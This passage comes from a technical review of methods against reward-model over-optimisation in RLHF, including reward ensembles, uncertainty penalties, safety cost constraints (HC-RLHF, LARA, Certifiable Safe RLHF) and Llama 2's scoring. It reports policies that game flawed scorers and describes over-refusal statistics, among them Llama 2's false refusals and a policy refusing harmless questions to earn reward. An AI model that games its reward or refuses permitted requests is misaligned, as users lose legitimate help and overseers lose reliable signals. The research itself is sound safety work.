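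Taking the minimum does no better against shared errors. If all five models overrate a response by 3, the lowest score is still about 3 too high. The minimum can also be less accurate than the mean. When individual errors are normally distributed and equally large on every response, its total error variance is 0.72, against 0.60 for the mean. Taking the minimum helps only if the models disagree more about overrated responses than about good ones.

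This may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which favours no feature of a response. Real people's preferences can consistently favour length or lists, and every reward model trained on them can learn the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles usually estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but are overconfident far from their training data, where the policy may end up during training.

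The independence of ensemble members is also difficult to measure. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a result that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, if three models each fail on half of a set of prompts, and the failures in every pair are independent, all three could fail together on a quarter of the prompts or on none.

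### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take about five times the memory and computation of one. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead used one language model with three output layers, called heads. Each head produces a score, and training uses the lowest. The shared part of the model does nearly all the computation, so extra heads add almost none.

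The researchers tested the method with a proxy and a policy of 1.3 billion parameters each and a gold model of 6.7 billion. Averaged over three seeds, the three-headed model reached a gold score similar to that of three full reward models, and both avoided the decline seen with a single reward model. The three-headed model also needed only one pass over the preference data, compared with three for each full model.

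This result is surprising given Eisenstein and colleagues' findings, because sharing most of the network should make errors more alike. The full ensemble may have been a weak comparison, since it had only three members. The simulation also used one gold model and one dataset of fairly simple instructions, so the heads may have shared few errors that a policy could exploit. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that another comparison found separate heads less effective against reward hacking than LoRA ensembles, in which each member adds its own small set of trainable weights to a shared model.

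Separate heads can disagree even when trained on the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads this way and scored the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench, including its safety part. The variance between heads ranged from 3 to 14, and the average exceeded 4 in every part. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and a difference of 2 between two responses' scores already implies an 88% preference. But some of the variance may be harmless, because the paper measured it on single responses and not on score differences, which are unaffected when one head scores every response higher than another does.

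The same approach works without separate reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies with DPO and converts each into a reward with the formula given earlier. It then corrects each reward using data outside that policy's training set, so that the rewards share a common zero point, and takes the minimum.

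### A reward model that outputs a distribution

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained PURM to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, which define a normal distribution of possible scores. To calculate the probability that one response is preferred to another, PURM averages the usual logistic function over the distribution of the difference between their scores, which has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂².

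Ordinary comparisons are enough to train σ. Suppose the two responses' means differ by 2. The model gives the response with the higher mean an 88% chance of winning if the variance is zero, and a 78% chance if the variance is 4. If the labeller preferred that response, the smaller variance fits the data better. If the labeller chose the other one, the larger variance fits better because it raises the probability of that choice from 12% to 22%. So σ tends to grow where the model's predictions conflict with the labels.

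Sun and colleagues don't use σ directly as the penalty. They measure how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of many other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract ten times the average overlap from the score. For two normal distributions, the overlap is

√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

Oddly, this measure gives a smaller penalty to responses with unusually high mean scores, unless their σ is also large. If all responses have σ = 1 and the others have a mean of 0, a response with a mean of 0 gets the full penalty of 10, while one with a mean of 4 gets a penalty of only 1.4. Over-optimised responses may have such unusually high scores.

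The researchers compared PURM with five-member ensembles. All the reward models had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-3B, with PPO. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers against GPT-4o's. The table also includes the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Accuracy, safety | Accuracy, overall | Highest win rate | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
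| Single | 75.3% | 82.9% | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five, mean | 78.6% | 84.8% | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five, minimum | 73.9% | 82.4% | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five, variance penalty | 76.0% | 84.0% | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 76.8% | 84.2% | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the peak by about 250 steps, but two of the three had a lower peak than the single model, and the third barely improved on it. The mean of five models was the most accurate scorer but led to the worst policy in the table. PURM did best and used about a fifth of the ensembles' compute.

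That lead needs confirmation, because Sun and colleagues give no range across repeated runs, and they chose PURM's penalty weight after comparing several values but kept the ensembles' variance penalty at the weight of 0.5 used in earlier work. Their tests of the uncertainty estimates are more convincing. PURM's uncertainty rose as they reversed more training labels, up to half of them, and was higher for mathematics, law and foreign languages than for ordinary chat. The ensembles' disagreement was about the same in every subject, as expected from Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation.

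### Whether uncertainty should lower or raise a score

These methods choose the size of the penalty by trial and error. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the size from two general principles, which give opposite answers. They treat the reward for a response as a random variable with a known distribution and look for a single *effective reward* to use in its place.

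The first principle is Bayesian. Recall that the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β). Hahami and colleagues interpret this factor as the likelihood that the response is optimal, and average it over the possible values of r. The effective reward is then the number that gives the same factor:

β ln E[exp(r/β)].

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(tr) is exp(μt + σ²t²/2). Setting t = 1/β gives an effective reward of

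μ + σ²/(2β).

This principle *rewards* uncertainty, because a possible high score raises the average of the exponential more than an equally likely low score reduces it.

The second principle is robustness. An imaginary adversary replaces the believed distribution with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. For a normal distribution, the adversary's best move is to lower the mean by some amount d and leave the variance alone. This costs βd²/(2σ²), so the adversary minimises

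μ − d + βd²/(2σ²).

The minimum is at d = σ²/β, where the effective reward is

μ − σ²/(2β).

This principle penalises uncertainty by exactly the amount that the Bayesian principle adds for it. At β = 0.1, a response with a variance of 0.2 loses one point under this principle and gains one point under the Bayesian one.

Neither adjustment follows from maximising the expected true reward. The training objective weights each response's reward by the probability of that response, so averaging over uncertainty in the rewards leaves only the mean reward, μ. The case for a penalty is that training favours overrated responses, so the scores of the responses it finds are too high on average.

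The robust formula also connects the three ensemble rules. For any distribution, the effective reward is −β ln E[exp(−r/β)], which approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus a variance penalty with weight 1/(2β). The weight of 0.5 in the first example corresponds to β = 1. The exact formula then scores response A at 0.6, but the variance penalty lowers its score to −0.9, below the score from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance penalty can be excessive in this way when β is small, but they still recommend it for small ensembles, where more detailed features of the distribution are hard to estimate.

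The formula's weights can be much larger than those researchers have used. For a KL weight of 0.01, it gives a variance weight of 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.1 in PPO runs with that KL weight. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen weight may compensate for variances that don't match the real uncertainty. They also note that the adversary's cost need not equal the KL weight, so the strength of the penalty must again be chosen. With five ensemble members, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues' paper contains no training experiments, so nobody has shown that its recommended weight produces better policies.

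### The cost of caution

A cautious rule can't distinguish an overrated response from an excellent one that some models underrate. If five models score an unusual but correct answer 4, 4, 3, 3 and 0, a rule that takes the minimum gives it 0, and the policy learns to prefer an ordinary answer that every model scores at 1. Helpfulness falls most on unusual requests, where reward models have seen the fewest examples.

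The size of this loss varied across the experiments. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-N tests with 3-billion-parameter models, using the minimum instead of the mean lowered the win rate by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. When Sun and colleagues raised their penalty weight from 10 to 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. With the weight at zero, it did about as well as with an ordinary reward model.

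Penalizing uncertain reward scores doesn't always make a policy more cautious towards users. In two examples from Sun and colleagues, a policy trained with the ordinary reward model refused harmless questions, while the one trained with PURM answered them. Refusing had apparently become a way to earn a high score, and the uncertainty penalty discouraged it.

### Ensembles of safety models under a constraint

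No published experiment appears to have trained a language model under a safety constraint set by an ensemble of cost models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes several successors to Safe RLHF, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs and one that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, but none that combines several cost models. The closest of these to an ensemble approach, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), makes the safety constraint deliberately pessimistic.

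Outside language models, *BCPPO* (2026) trains several cost critics, which predict the future cost of taking an action in a given state, each on a different random sample of the data. It uses their average prediction in the constraint and penalizes the policy separately for their disagreement, which avoids counting the predicted cost twice. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) reports that an ensemble of five had a 96% success rate, although one member reached only 78% alone. The ensembles in that study generally did as well as their best member, but no better. Neither result shows how cost models trained on human judgments of text would behave.

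The earlier example with normally distributed scores illustrates what averaging could achieve. Suppose the true safety variance is 1, the required gain is 2, β = 0.5 and κ = 1, and each cost model has an error variance of 1, half of which is again shared.

| Cost models | Reliability | True safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mean of five | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Mean of very many | 0.67 | 0.67 |
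| Mean of five, nothing shared | 0.83 | 1.33 |

Averaging five models recovers a quarter of the required gain, and further members add little.

Taking the maximum cost would catch more harm but raise more false alarms. If five cost models each miss 20% of harmful answers independently, all five miss only 0.03% of them. But if each also wrongly flags 5% of safe answers independently, the ensemble wrongly flags 23% of them. If the models make exactly the same mistakes, the rates stay at 20% and 5%, so the ensemble adds computation without improving protection. The three versions of Llama Guard that judged empty responses by the prompt are a real example of safety models sharing an error.

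Taking the maximum also makes a fixed cost limit stricter. With an individual error variance of 0.5, the highest of five scores is on average 0.8 above their mean, regardless of how safe the response is. A limit of 0 on the maximum therefore requires an average cost of about −0.8, which raises λ and makes the policy less helpful. With a safety margin, the extra 0.8 is also added to the reference policy's cost and cancels out. The constraint then becomes stricter only if the cost models disagree more about the trained policy's responses than about the reference policy's.

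## Experiments with calibration, statistical margins and improved cost models

Averaging several cost models does little to reduce errors they all share. Developers can instead keep one cost model and correct its scale, tighten the cost limit, choose λ more carefully, or retrain the model on better data. Papers use similar terms for these remedies, such as "calibrated", "high-confidence" and "certifiable", but the remedies reduce different errors.

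| Remedy | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the scores | Score differences that are all too large or too small | Wrong rankings and missed harms |
| Add a statistical margin to the average cost | Luck in the sample of prompts and responses | Errors in the cost model |
| Calculate λ from a sample of scored responses | A poor balance between the two scorers | Errors in either scorer |
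| Train a better cost model | False alarms and missed harms | Harms missing from the new training data |
| Compare scores with human labels | Average bias on the trained policy's responses | Mistakes that the labellers share |

### Rescaling a scorer's output

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same constant, T, so it calibrates a scorer without changing how it ranks responses. It can still change the trained policy, because the required gain b is measured in the scorer's units and stays fixed when the scores are rescaled.

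In the earlier two-response example, the risky and cautious responses have true safety scores of −1 and +1, with β = 1 and b = 0.5. Suppose an overconfident safety model doubles both scores.

| Safety scores | Required gain b | λ | Probability of the cautious response | True safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and +2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| −2 and +2 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 75% | 0.50 |
| −1 and +1, after scaling with T = 2 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 75% | 0.50 |

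Doubling the margin and halving the scores produce the same policy, because training uses only the product of λ and the safety score. A developer who corrects the scale must therefore also recalculate λ. Keeping λ at 0.52 after halving the scores would lower the probability of the cautious response to 51%.

Temperature scaling doesn't affect a limit of 0 on average cost, which Dai and colleagues used in their first round, because dividing every cost by the same positive number can't change the sign of the average. It does affect their later limit of −3, which becomes as strict as −6 on the original scale when T = 2. If developers average probabilities instead of costs, the temperature matters at any limit. For example, a cost of −4 implies a 1.8% risk before scaling and a 12% risk after scaling with T = 2.

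Developers can also use demonstrations as a reference point, by scoring good human-written answers with the reward model and training the policy to match their average score instead of maximising it. If the demonstrations average 3 and the policy reaches 5, the extra two points may be reward model error. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of human-written summaries to zero, which makes this comparison easy. Developers could similarly use careful human answers to dangerous prompts to estimate how low the average cost needs to be. This method limits how far training pushes the average score, but it doesn't correct the scores of individual responses, and it could hold back a policy that writes better answers than people.

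### A statistical margin on the average cost

A policy's average cost on a finite sample can fall below the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses this error with a method called HC-RLHF. The method splits the prompts into two parts, trains a policy on one part under a deliberately strict constraint, and tests it on the other. The test calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

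average cost + t · s/√m.

Here m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For 90% confidence and a large sample, t is about 1.28. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer may go back to an earlier model.

The researchers used 4,000 test prompts and accepted a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe policy. If the standard deviation of the costs, s, is 10, roughly that of Beaver-v1's costs in the constrained DPO experiment, the upper bound on the average cost is only 0.2 above the measured average.

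The constraint during training is much stricter. Training compares many versions of the policy on the same data, so it can favour one that looks safe by chance. To offset this, the method requires

average cost + K · s ≤ limit, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m,

where B is the batch size. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 because they gave a good balance in practice. With B = 128, K is about 0.5, so at s = 10 the average has to be 5 below the limit. That is about 25 times the margin in the final test.

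The term K · s also penalises variation in cost, which changes how much each response counts. With K = 0.5, a small increase in cost matters twice as much for a response two standard deviations above the average cost as for one at the average. Making a response slightly safer brings no benefit if its cost is already two standard deviations below the average. This partly prevents very safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, although the constraint still concerns an average.

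### What the high-confidence guarantee covers

The paper proves that the method has a probability of at most δ, here 10%, of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit. Such a policy can pass only if the upper confidence bound falls below its true average cost, which happens at most 10% of the time. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, a reasonable approximation with thousands of responses. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption if costs are bounded, but for costs between −20 and +20 it raises the margin from 0.2 to 0.7.

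In this theorem, "true average cost" means the average score that the learned cost model would give over unlimited prompts. The guarantee therefore covers sampling error but not errors in the cost model. Increasing the test from 4,000 to 100,000 responses would reduce the margin from 0.2 to 0.04, but if the cost model underestimated average harm by 0.4, it would still do so on the larger test.

The meaning of the limit is also uncertain. Unlike Dai and colleagues, the researchers trained their cost model only on harmfulness comparisons, without the loss on safe and unsafe labels. Comparisons alone can't fix a zero point, but the researchers nevertheless treat responses with costs above zero as harmful. Their test can therefore certify that the average cost is below zero, but not that zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

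The guarantee holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and the paper acknowledges that new attacks could break it. The guarantee also counts "no solution found" as safe, although the earlier model that a developer goes back to might be unsafe. If a developer keeps training and testing new policies until one passes, the chance of passing an unsafe policy grows. For example, if five unsafe policies each have a 10% chance of passing an independent test, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes.

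### Results of HC-RLHF

In the main experiment on the guarantee, the researchers ran the method 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, 1,000 training examples and a limit of 0. Every policy passed the safety test and met the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only 4% of the time. The safety test never had to reject a policy, so the experiment shows that the strict training constraint worked but gives little evidence about whether the test would catch a bad policy.

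In a second experiment, Llama 3.2-3B was trained once at each of five cost limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. This result is expected given HC-RLHF's larger training margin, and Safe RLHF might also have passed if trained with a stricter limit. Both experiments used the same learned cost model to measure the results.

GPT-4o-mini provided an outside check by comparing answers to 100 new prompts from policies trained with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF.

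| Base model | Quality | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

HC-RLHF was ahead on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but more clearly on helpfulness. If the two methods were equally safe, harmlessness differences at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. A stricter safety constraint would not normally make answers more helpful, so something else may have contributed to the helpfulness gain. HC-RLHF used a version of the REINFORCE algorithm that compares two responses to each prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues designed Safe RLHF around PPO. If the baseline kept PPO, the different algorithm could explain part of the gain.

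### Calculating λ for use at inference time

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, applies a safety constraint without training the policy. Its method, LARA, calculates λ once and then uses r − λc to choose among the policy's responses. It finds λ by minimising Huang and colleagues' dual function, with a limit on average cost in place of the safety margin. The function is convex in λ, so a binary search finds the minimum quickly. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which took about two minutes, and kept a λ near the top of the resulting range as a precaution.

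The paper also bounds the error in λ, but the bound is too loose to be useful for choosing a sample size. If β and the largest reward, cost and λ are all 1, the part of the bound that depends on K, the number of responses per prompt, is about 1,545/√K. Reducing that part to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt.

λ is exact only for the tilted policy, although the paper also describes it as exact for best-of-N because both the dual function and best-of-N deal with complete responses. In the two-response example, the correct λ of 1.05 makes the tilted policy choose the cautious response 75% of the time. Best-of-2 with the same λ also chooses it 75% of the time, but best-of-4 chooses it 94% of the time and gains 0.88 in safety, more than the 0.5 the developer asked for. The appendix describes a related problem and recommends an N at least as large as the number of responses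 per prompt in the calibration sample.

Methods that steer the model token by token depart further from the theory. A decoder that followed the tilted policy exactly would multiply each possible next token's probability by the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over all possible continuations of the response. No one can compute that average for a language model, so these decoders score the unfinished text or predict the score of the finished response. The paper therefore calls λ a heuristic in this setting.

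### Results of LARA

The researchers varied the limit for Llama 3.2-3B with best-of-20.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost of the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

As measured by the learned cost model, the average cost was slightly below every achievable limit. Even a very large λ lowered the average cost by only about 1, because best-of-20 can only choose among answers that the original model writes. Near the lowest achievable cost, the required λ is also very sensitive to scorer bias. An error of 0.25 in average cost could change it by a factor of about three or ten.

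The next experiment compared methods on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, with public reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project as judges. Among the methods that leave the model unchanged, best-of-20 with the calculated λ had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which fine-tunes the model, and roughly as harmless. Safe RLHF did best overall. The three token-by-token methods gave safer but less helpful answers than the model with only supervised tuning. CD-Q, the strongest of the three, predicts what an unfinished answer will score once it is complete. Scoring unfinished text more directly gave the weakest results.

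GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-20 responses, by contrast, barely changed when λ rose from 0 to 0.6 and then to 2. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the public reward and cost models. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, and they recommend the public models for judging the trade-off.

That explanation is plausible, but the public models were trained on closely related human judgments and may share errors with the scorers that selected the responses. If so, part of the measured safety gain would not be real. The gain was also small, at 0.63 between λ = 0 and λ = 0.6, so an outside judge might have missed a real improvement. Human ratings of the same responses would help distinguish these possibilities.

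### A cost model trained on safe and unsafe labels

Statistical margins and a better λ both keep the existing cost model, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces it. Its main criticism is that training on comparisons makes a cost model penalise harmless responses. When two responses are both safe, the ranking loss still pushes the less safe one towards a higher cost, possibly above zero.

The paper supports the criticism with an example in which a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9 and another response is safe but slightly worse. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons, or two for every safety label. At that ratio, the loss is lowest when the slightly worse response has a cost of about +0.1, which marks it as unsafe.

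This result depends on holding the first cost at −0.9. If training can lower both costs, values of −10 and −5 satisfy the ranking and the labels almost perfectly, and the loss per label falls from 1.4 to about 0.02. The count of comparisons is also questionable, because the Safe RLHF loss includes two label terms for every comparison, one for each response, so comparisons don't outnumber labels as the dataset grows. A cost model could still make the mistake if it has too little capacity or data, but the example doesn't prove that comparisons make it unavoidable.

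The replacement is a classifier built on Llama 2-7B-chat and trained on 2,500 responses labelled directly as safe or unsafe. It outputs the probability that a response is unsafe. Many of the training responses were answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Others were harmless answers containing words such as "hacking". The labellers marked as unsafe any information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's stated purpose.

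The researchers also trained a version on the Safe RLHF data and tested it against the original cost model on 1,000 labelled responses.

| Cost model | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 422 of 466 | 0 of 534 |
| New classifier | 22 of 466 | 8 of 534 |

These figures give the Safe RLHF model an overall accuracy of 58%, far below the sign accuracy of 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported. A misplaced threshold could produce this pattern, because it would flag nearly everything without changing how the model ranks responses. Comparing the two models across all thresholds would show how much of the difference comes from better judgment of harm.

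### The fixed penalty and the ablations

During training, the method maximises

average reward − λ · max(average cost − d, 0),

where d is the limit and λ stays fixed. The paper proves that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The proof takes the average reward to be non-negative. If it can be as low as −R_max, λ has to be twice as large.

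The researchers used λ = 20. For rewards between 0 and 10, the theorem then allows the average probability of harm to exceed the limit by up to 0.5. Reducing this to 0.01 would take λ = 1,000. The published settings list limits of −0.4 and −0.5. A probability can't be negative, so if training used the classifier's probabilities directly, the penalty was always active and the method amounted to subtracting 20 times the cost from the reward.

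An ablation tested the effects of the new cost model and the new penalty separately. The researchers trained policies with each combination of cost model and penalty, then tested them on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench. People judged the responses, and the researchers also used WildGuard, an external guard model, to assess their safety.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, people | Safe and helpful, people | Safe, WildGuard |
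|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing λ | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed λ | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Changing λ | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed λ | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

People and an outside model found the same order, which is better evidence than the classifier's own scores. Replacing only the penalty raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 points, and replacing only the cost model raised it by 14. Replacing both raised it by 34.5 points, more than the sum of those gains.

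The difference in scale may explain part of the extra gain. A probability can rise by at most 1, while Safe RLHF costs can differ by 10 or more. If the runs with the new classifier and a changing λ kept Safe RLHF's starting value of 1 and its small step size, λ may have stayed too low for the new scale. The fixed λ of 20 would not have had this problem.

A fixed penalty still needs tuning. With λ fixed at 30, all responses were classified as safe, but many became less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe.

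The advantage over other methods was smaller in direct comparisons. On 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new policy to Safe RLHF's for harmlessness 59% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Against SACPO and P-SACPO, which are built on DPO-style training, the win rates were 52% and 51%.

### What "certifiable" means when the classifier can be wrong

The theorem limits the classifier's average output, not the share of responses that people would call unsafe. In a test with 1,000 responses from the new policy, the classifier classified 898 as safe, and human reviewers judged 56 of those unsafe. If this 6% error rate held, a policy with a perfect classifier score would still produce about one unsafe response in 16. Further training could raise the rate by favouring unsafe responses that the classifier misses.

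The old cost model was wrong about as often as the new one when it called a response safe, with 13 errors in 230. Its main weakness was false alarms, as it flagged at least 625 responses that reviewers considered safe. Replacing it should therefore mainly reduce needless refusals and allow more helpful answers. The researchers acknowledge that 2,500 examples can't cover every kind of harm and that new jailbreaks may defeat the model.

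### Correcting the margin with human labels

A developer can measure a safety model's bias directly by asking people to judge a random sample of the trained policy's responses on the same scale. Suppose the required gain is 2.0 and the policy meets it exactly according to the safety model, but people judge the gain to be 1.6. The measured bias is 0.4, so the developer adds 0.4 to the margin, sets b = 2.4, recalculates λ and trains again.

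A stricter constraint selects more strongly for responses that the model overrates, so the true gain would now be less than the 2.0 implied by a constant bias of 0.4. In the earlier Gaussian example, a reliability of 0.8 gives the same starting bias of 0.4 when helpfulness and safety are unrelated.

| Training run | Required gain b | True gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
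| After one correction | 2.40 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| After two corrections | 2.48 | 1.98 | 0.50 |

The developer therefore needs new labels after each run. The correction can also fail if the original model can't achieve the higher margin. In the LARA experiment, tightening the limit of −4 by 0.4 would raise λ from 0.6 to somewhere between 1.7 and 17.

A bias measured on a small sample is uncertain. If the difference between human and model scores has a standard deviation of 1, then 100 labels give an upper 90% confidence bound of 0.53 on a measured bias of 0.4. Using 0.53 in the correction would apply HC-RLHF's statistical idea to the scorer's error as well as to sampling error.

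People can also test the policy without the safety model's scale. If they label 230 random responses and find none unsafe, the developer can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of the policy's responses to similar prompts are unsafe, provided the labels are right. Du and colleagues' theoretical algorithm uses labels like these to adjust λ.

A larger margin doesn't help when the safety model gives harmful and safe responses the same score. In the earlier example with disguised harmful answers, 83% of responses were harmful at β = 0.1. Raising the margin to its maximum would remove the openly harmful answers but still leave 81% of responses harmful, because λ favours refusals and disguised answers equally. The developer would have to retrain the safety model on the new labels.

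## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used small or open models in research settings. Developers of widely used models have also disclosed problems with their own scorers, so we know such problems occur in large-scale training and can reach the public. These disclosures rarely show how much of a problem was due to the scorer, because developers usually change the data, the weights on different scores and other training settings at the same time.

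### How Llama 2 combined its scores

*Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's reward models in unusual detail. Meta collected about 1.4 million preference comparisons and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It converted each model's output to a score between 0 and 1.

The safety model matched annotators' preferences on 64.5% of held-out safety comparisons. Its accuracy was 94.3% when annotators considered one response significantly better, but only 55.3% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. The helpfulness model was almost as accurate on the same comparisons, at 62.8% overall.

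Unlike the constrained methods described earlier, Llama 2 had no multiplier λ. Its training used one of the two scores for each response:

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

Meta then converted the chosen score to log-odds, standardised it and subtracted a KL penalty.

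On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so it missed 45% of unsafe responses. The threshold made no difference on tagged prompts, because training used the safety score for them anyway. On untagged prompts, if an unsafe response scored above the threshold, training rewarded it only for helpfulness.

One of Meta's examples is a detailed answer about how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, which scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt had no tag, training would use the 0.98, because the safety score is above the 0.15 threshold. If the safety score were 0.14, training would use that instead, so a tiny change in wording could raise the training score by 0.84. A policy could therefore learn phrasings that score just above 0.15 for safety. Meta doesn't report whether this happened, but human raters found violations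 in only about 4% of the 34-billion-parameter model's responses to adversarial prompts.

The threshold also wrongly flagged some safe responses. Annotators labeled about 44% of responses in the safety data as unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the published precision and recall imply that about 5% of safe responses were flagged. False alarms were probably rarer on ordinary prompts, because Meta's test prompts were designed to provoke unsafe answers.

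### False refusals as safety data increased

Meta also trained six versions of the model with between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety samples, while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed. More safety data greatly improved the average safety score on risky prompts, and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

However, false refusals increased. On the ordinary helpfulness test set, they rose from one case (0.006%) to eight (0.05%). On 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, they rose from 15% to 27%. The first increase was too small to affect the average helpfulness score over about 16,000 prompts, so that score did not reveal the problem. Meta used a trained classifier to count refusals, so these figures depend on its accuracy.

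The next table shows scores for some of the example answers in *Llama 2*. Every safety score here is above 0.15, so training would use the safety score only if the prompt had a tag, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

| Request | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes for a comedy roast | Offers a mild joke | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Jokes for a comedy roast | Refuses | 0.93 | 0.38 |
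| The taste of a dessert called "sex in a pan" | Describes a savoury dish by mistake | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| The taste of a dessert called "sex in a pan" | Refuses | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Role-play about going out for pizza | Accepts | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Role-play about going out for pizza | Declines and objects to the user's language | 0.70 | 0.04 |

For the first two requests, a mistaken tag would make a refusal score higher than an answer. The scorers are a less likely cause of the pizza refusal, because both gave the friendly answer a higher score.

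The experiment can't show how much the safety model contributed to false refusals, because Meta varied the amount of safety data and not the safety model's accuracy. Meta describes the experiment as part of its RLHF work but says these runs followed the supervised-tuning procedure. If they did, the policies may have learned to refuse directly from the examples.

A more recent experiment shows that the form of safety examples can matter more than their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different sets of these examples. When the examples were bare refusals, the model's compliance with harmless but dangerous-looking prompts fell from 46% with 256 examples to 18% with 2,048. When the examples contained only the reasons for declining, compliance was 65% with 256 examples and 67% with 1,024. In all these runs, the models complied with at most 6% of harmful prompts.

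Instructions given to a model after training also affect how often it refuses. In *XSTest* (2023), an outside test with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them in one configuration and 14% in another. A Mistral model fully refused two prompts, but a system prompt telling it to be careful raised its refusal rate to 9.6%. A high refusal rate in a deployed product is therefore weak evidence of a faulty safety model.

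### Meta's checks for over-optimisation

Meta found that its reward models could quickly lose accuracy on responses from a new policy, so it collected new comparisons every week and retrained the reward models as the policy changed. To check whether the policy was exploiting these models, Meta compared their scores with those of a more general reward model trained on public datasets. Exploitation should have made the two sets of scores diverge. Meta saw no divergence and suggested that the regular updates may have helped prevent it.

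This check was not fully independent, because Meta had also used public preference data to train its own reward models. Those models and the one used for the check could have learned the same bias, such as a preference for long answers. When GPT-4 replaced Meta's reward models as the judge, Llama 2's advantage over ChatGPT shrank, although its win rate stayed above 60%. The drop may reflect some over-optimisation, or it could come from GPT-4's own preferences.

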